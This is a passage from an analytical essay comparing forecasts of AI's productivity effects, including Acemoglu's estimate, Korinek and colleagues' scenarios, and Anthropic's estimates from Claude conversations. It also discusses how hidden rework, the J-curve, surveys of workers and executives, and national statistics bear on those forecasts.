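Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, use the same kind of multiplication and get a much larger number. They work at Anthropic, or with it, and describe three scenarios for 2030 without saying how likely each is. Their middle scenario, which they call "substantial", compares with Acemoglu's forecast like this:

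| | Acemoglu | Korinek and colleagues, substantial scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work that AI could affect | 19.9% | 30% |
| Part of it done with AI | 23% | 40% |
| Saving where people use AI | 27% | 36% (0.45 in logarithms) |
| Labour's share | about 53.5% | 60% |
| TFP gain | 0.66% after ten years | about 3% by 2030 |

Most of the gap between the two forecasts comes from the share of the economy's labour tasks that AI performs, which is 4.6% in Acemoglu's forecast and 12% in the other. Replacing 4.6% with 12% in Acemoglu's calculation, and changing nothing else, raises his result from 0.66% to 1.7%.

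If later rework cancelled a third of the gain in the substantial scenario, the 0.45 would fall to 0.30. TFP would still rise by about 2.2%, more than three times Acemoglu's figure with no deduction for rework. So rework matters for both forecasts, but it isn't the main reason they differ.

In this scenario, GDP rises by 8.3%, more than TFP, because companies also invest more. With the paper's numbers, the capital stock is about 14% larger than without AI, which accounts for roughly five of the 8.3 points. Part of that contribution doesn't depend on the size of the saving, because when a machine takes over a task in the model, the task's whole wage bill moves to capital, even if the machine is barely cheaper. A given percentage of rework therefore cuts the GDP forecast by less than it cuts the TFP forecast.

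Korinek and colleagues compare their scenarios with other forecasts. The modest scenario, with GDP 1.6% higher in 2030, is slightly above Acemoglu's estimate and similar to the OECD's. The substantial scenario is in line with forecasts that banks and consultancies published in 2023, such as Briggs and Kodnani's 1.5 percentage points of extra labour productivity growth a year. The extreme scenario, with GDP 32% higher, is far above these forecasts.

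### Anthropic's estimates from Claude conversations

Anthropic has also made estimates from conversations with its model Claude, rather than from trials. In November 2025, it had Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimate how long each task would have taken a professional without AI and how long it took with AI. By these estimates, the average task would have taken 1.4 hours without AI, and AI cut the time by about 80%. The researchers weighted each kind of task by its share of American wages and assumed no gain for tasks that didn't appear in the sample. They calculated that if everyone came to use 2025's AI for all the observed tasks within ten years, annual labour productivity growth would be 1.8 percentage points higher.

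Anthropic's estimate corresponds to about 1.1 percentage points of TFP growth a year, 16 times Acemoglu's figure. Anthropic assumes universal adoption and an 80% saving, while Acemoglu assumes 23% adoption and a 27% saving.

The 80% saving covers only time spent in the conversation. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't see the time people spend checking and refining the result afterwards. Suppose a task of 84 minutes takes 17 minutes with Claude, and the user then spends another 17 minutes checking the result elsewhere. The time with AI doubles, and the saving falls from 80% to 60%. Because the method uses logarithms, the gain it calculates falls by 43%. If the same were true of every task, the 1.8 points would fall to about 1.0.

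Claude's time estimates are also rough. On 1,000 software tasks with recorded times, their rank correlation with the actual times was 0.44, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect ranking. The test covered only estimates of how long tasks take without Claude.

In January 2026, Anthropic repeated the exercise with a million conversations and accounted for failed tasks. It also used a sample from its API, which companies use to build Claude into their own software.

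| Adjustment | Claude.ai | API |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 points a year | 1.8 points a year |
| For failed tasks | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| For failed tasks and bottlenecks within jobs | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The bottleneck adjustment assumes that the tasks in a job are poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of 0.5. For example, a teacher who plans lessons faster still spends as long in the classroom. Adding even 1.0 percentage point a year would return American productivity growth to the rates of the late 1990s and early 2000s.

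The adjustment for failures is probably too small. It multiplies the logarithm of the time saving by the success rate. Suppose a one-hour task takes 12 minutes with AI, and a third of attempts fail. Under this method, the task takes the equivalent of 20.5 minutes. But if the worker has to start over without AI after each failure, the average is 12 + (60 ÷ 3) = 32 minutes. Anthropic justifies its method by arguing that people may use AI only for the parts of a task it handles well. Someone who can repair a failed draft also needs less than the full hour, so the true average may lie between the two figures. Neither figure includes the time needed to discover that a draft has failed.

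The choice of which tasks to include affects the estimate even more than failed tasks do. The main estimate includes only tasks that make up at least 0.02% of conversations, a threshold Anthropic chose because it reproduces the earlier estimate of 1.8 points a year. The agreement between the November and January figures is therefore not independent confirmation. Including every task that appears in at least 15 of the million conversations would raise the estimate to about five points a year.

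Both estimates leave out colleagues' review, repairs after the work is in use, and readers' time. They also leave out better AI and new ways of organising work, which could make the gain larger. Anthropic (2026) noted in its June report that it had lacked information about Claude's impact outside user sessions, and presented first results from a survey it had launched in April. Korinek's scenarios, published in September, start from assumptions about AI's capabilities and use instead of updating the 1.8 figure.

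### Rework as an investment

Early rework may also be necessary for later gains. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argue that a technology with many uses, such as electricity or computers, brings gains only after companies have redesigned their work around it by training people, changing procedures and writing software. National statistics count the hours this takes but mostly don't count the result as an investment. Measured productivity is therefore too low at first and too high later, when the statistics record the extra output but not the earlier investment that made it possible. Plotted over time, the measured effect dips and then rises, roughly like the letter J.

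Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that American total factor productivity would have been 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017 if the measure had counted the hidden investment that accompanied computer hardware and software.

Suppose two companies each spend 1,000 extra hours in their first year with AI. One spends them writing automatic tests and training its reviewers, which saves 500 hours in every later year. The other spends them repairing AI mistakes, and has to do the same every later year. Their first-year accounts look the same. After three years, the first company has recovered its 1,000 hours, while the second has lost 3,000.

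Three patterns in the data would favour investment over lasting waste:

- The extra hours per piece of work fall the longer a company has used AI, even if it keeps the same model.
- Companies that spend heavily on tests, training and reorganisation later do better than similar companies that adopted the same tools at the same time but spent little.
- The gains continue after this spending stops.

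If the rework is waste, the hours spent on it will grow as fast as output, and companies that did the most rework early on won't do better later. A rise in national productivity in 2028 wouldn't show whether the early rework was wasted, because better AI models could cause the rise even if all that rework had been wasted.

At the company that doubled its pull requests, most of the estimated gain came as developers accumulated AI-written code, not when they first adopted AI. This may be because they learned to use the tools better, but the tools also improved over those months, and nobody recorded the hours spent on rework.

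### What workers and companies report

Some of the best evidence from outside trials comes from Denmark. In late 2023 and 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that AI can help with, such as teaching, accounting and software development, and linked their answers to official data on pay and hours (*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, 2025). Workers who used chatbots reported saving about 3% of their working time. Neither earnings nor recorded hours changed noticeably, and the data rule out average effects of more than a percent or two.

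A 3% saving is consistent with the trials, because saving 27% of the time on tasks that make up 11% of someone's work saves 3% overall. Output may also have risen even though wages didn't, since employers may have kept the gain. The more relevant result for hidden costs is that AI created new tasks for some workers, including people who didn't use it. Teachers, for example, had to check whether pupils had used ChatGPT for their homework. A study of users' time savings would not count that work. The surveys predate most coding agents, so they are weak evidence about AI in 2026.

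Executives report small effects so far but expect larger ones. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of their companies used AI, but more than 80% had seen no effect on productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. That is far above Acemoglu's projection but well below the roughly 5.5% that Anthropic's unadjusted estimate would imply.

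Baslandze, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed around 750 corporate executives, mostly finance chiefs, for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*. The executives perceived larger gains than those calculated from revenue and employment. The researchers think revenue is probably lagging, which fits the J-curve. Hidden rework would produce the same gap, and so would the kind of misjudgement METR found among the developers it studied.

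In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. This is disappointing for a technology that spread and improved so quickly, but the figure only counts companies, so the gains of those that benefit could have doubled without changing it. Productivity can also rise without raising profit, because competition can force companies to pass savings on to customers.

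### Why national statistics can't settle it yet

Unlike trials, national statistics count all paid hours. If a developer saves two hours but three colleagues lose two hours between them, output per hour stays the same. The statistics leave out only unpaid time, such as the time a customer spends asking twice or a volunteer spends reading bad security reports.

The disadvantage is that everything else in the economy affects them too. American labour productivity rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. By Anthropic's figures, growth has averaged 2.1% a year since 1947 and 1.8% since 2019, so growth in the latest year was ordinary.

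Productivity growth looked much stronger in the third quarter alone. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports growth at an annual rate of 3.6%, though only 0.3% in manufacturing. By coincidence, adding Anthropic's 1.8 points to the average since 2019 also gives 3.6%. But growth varies a lot from quarter to quarter, and the official release didn't explain the rise.

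Revisions add to the uncertainty. Newsroom America reported 1.4% for the second quarter in August.

By November, the figure was 2.1%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026). These are annual rates, so the revision changed the level of productivity by a little under 0.2%. That is about two and a half years of the effect Acemoglu predicts for AI, which is too small for anyone to find in these data, with or without rework.

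A large effect would be easier to see, but perhaps not for a while. Almost all the divergence between Korinek's scenarios comes after 2027. According to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Anthropic's economists think the next year or two could show which path the economy is on, though other shocks may hide the early signs. An ordinary year of productivity growth could reflect either a small effect or the start of a large one.

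### What each outlook assumes about rework

In Korinek's extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows by 15% a year. That requires the time spent on checking to fall nearly as fast as the time spent on production. Otherwise, as in GDPval, the time people spend on review limits the speedup even if every draft is perfect. Machine-checked proofs remove this limit in parts of mathematics and software, but not in most office work.

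Faster research is the other possible source of rapid growth, but it contributes little in this model. Research spending is a fixed share of GDP, so a 5% increase in GDP raises annual TFP growth from 1.00% to at most 1.05%. Korinek and colleagues consider this a likely lower bound because they leave out some of the ways research and automation speed each other up. Other models that include such feedback can produce explosive growth, but that growth also depends on someone or something quickly telling good results from bad ones.

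*Slow growth as institutions adapt.* In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how people and organisations change than on what AI can do. They also see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. On this view, rework falls over years as companies learn where to check AI's work and who should check it. The J-curve describes the same process. If rework per task is as high after several years of reorganisation as it was at the start, this outlook is too optimistic.

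Acemoglu's forecast is low because it assumes companies will use AI for only 4.6% of work. It deducts nothing for later rework, so it doesn't depend on hidden costs being large. If companies used AI for all the work it could affect, the same 27% saving would raise TFP by 2.9% instead of 0.66%. The forecast assumes they will use it for only 23% of that work, and the time needed to check AI output is a plausible reason they wouldn't use it for the rest. But the 23% comes from comparing the cost of computer vision systems with the wages they would replace, so it doesn't measure how long people take to check a contract or a report.
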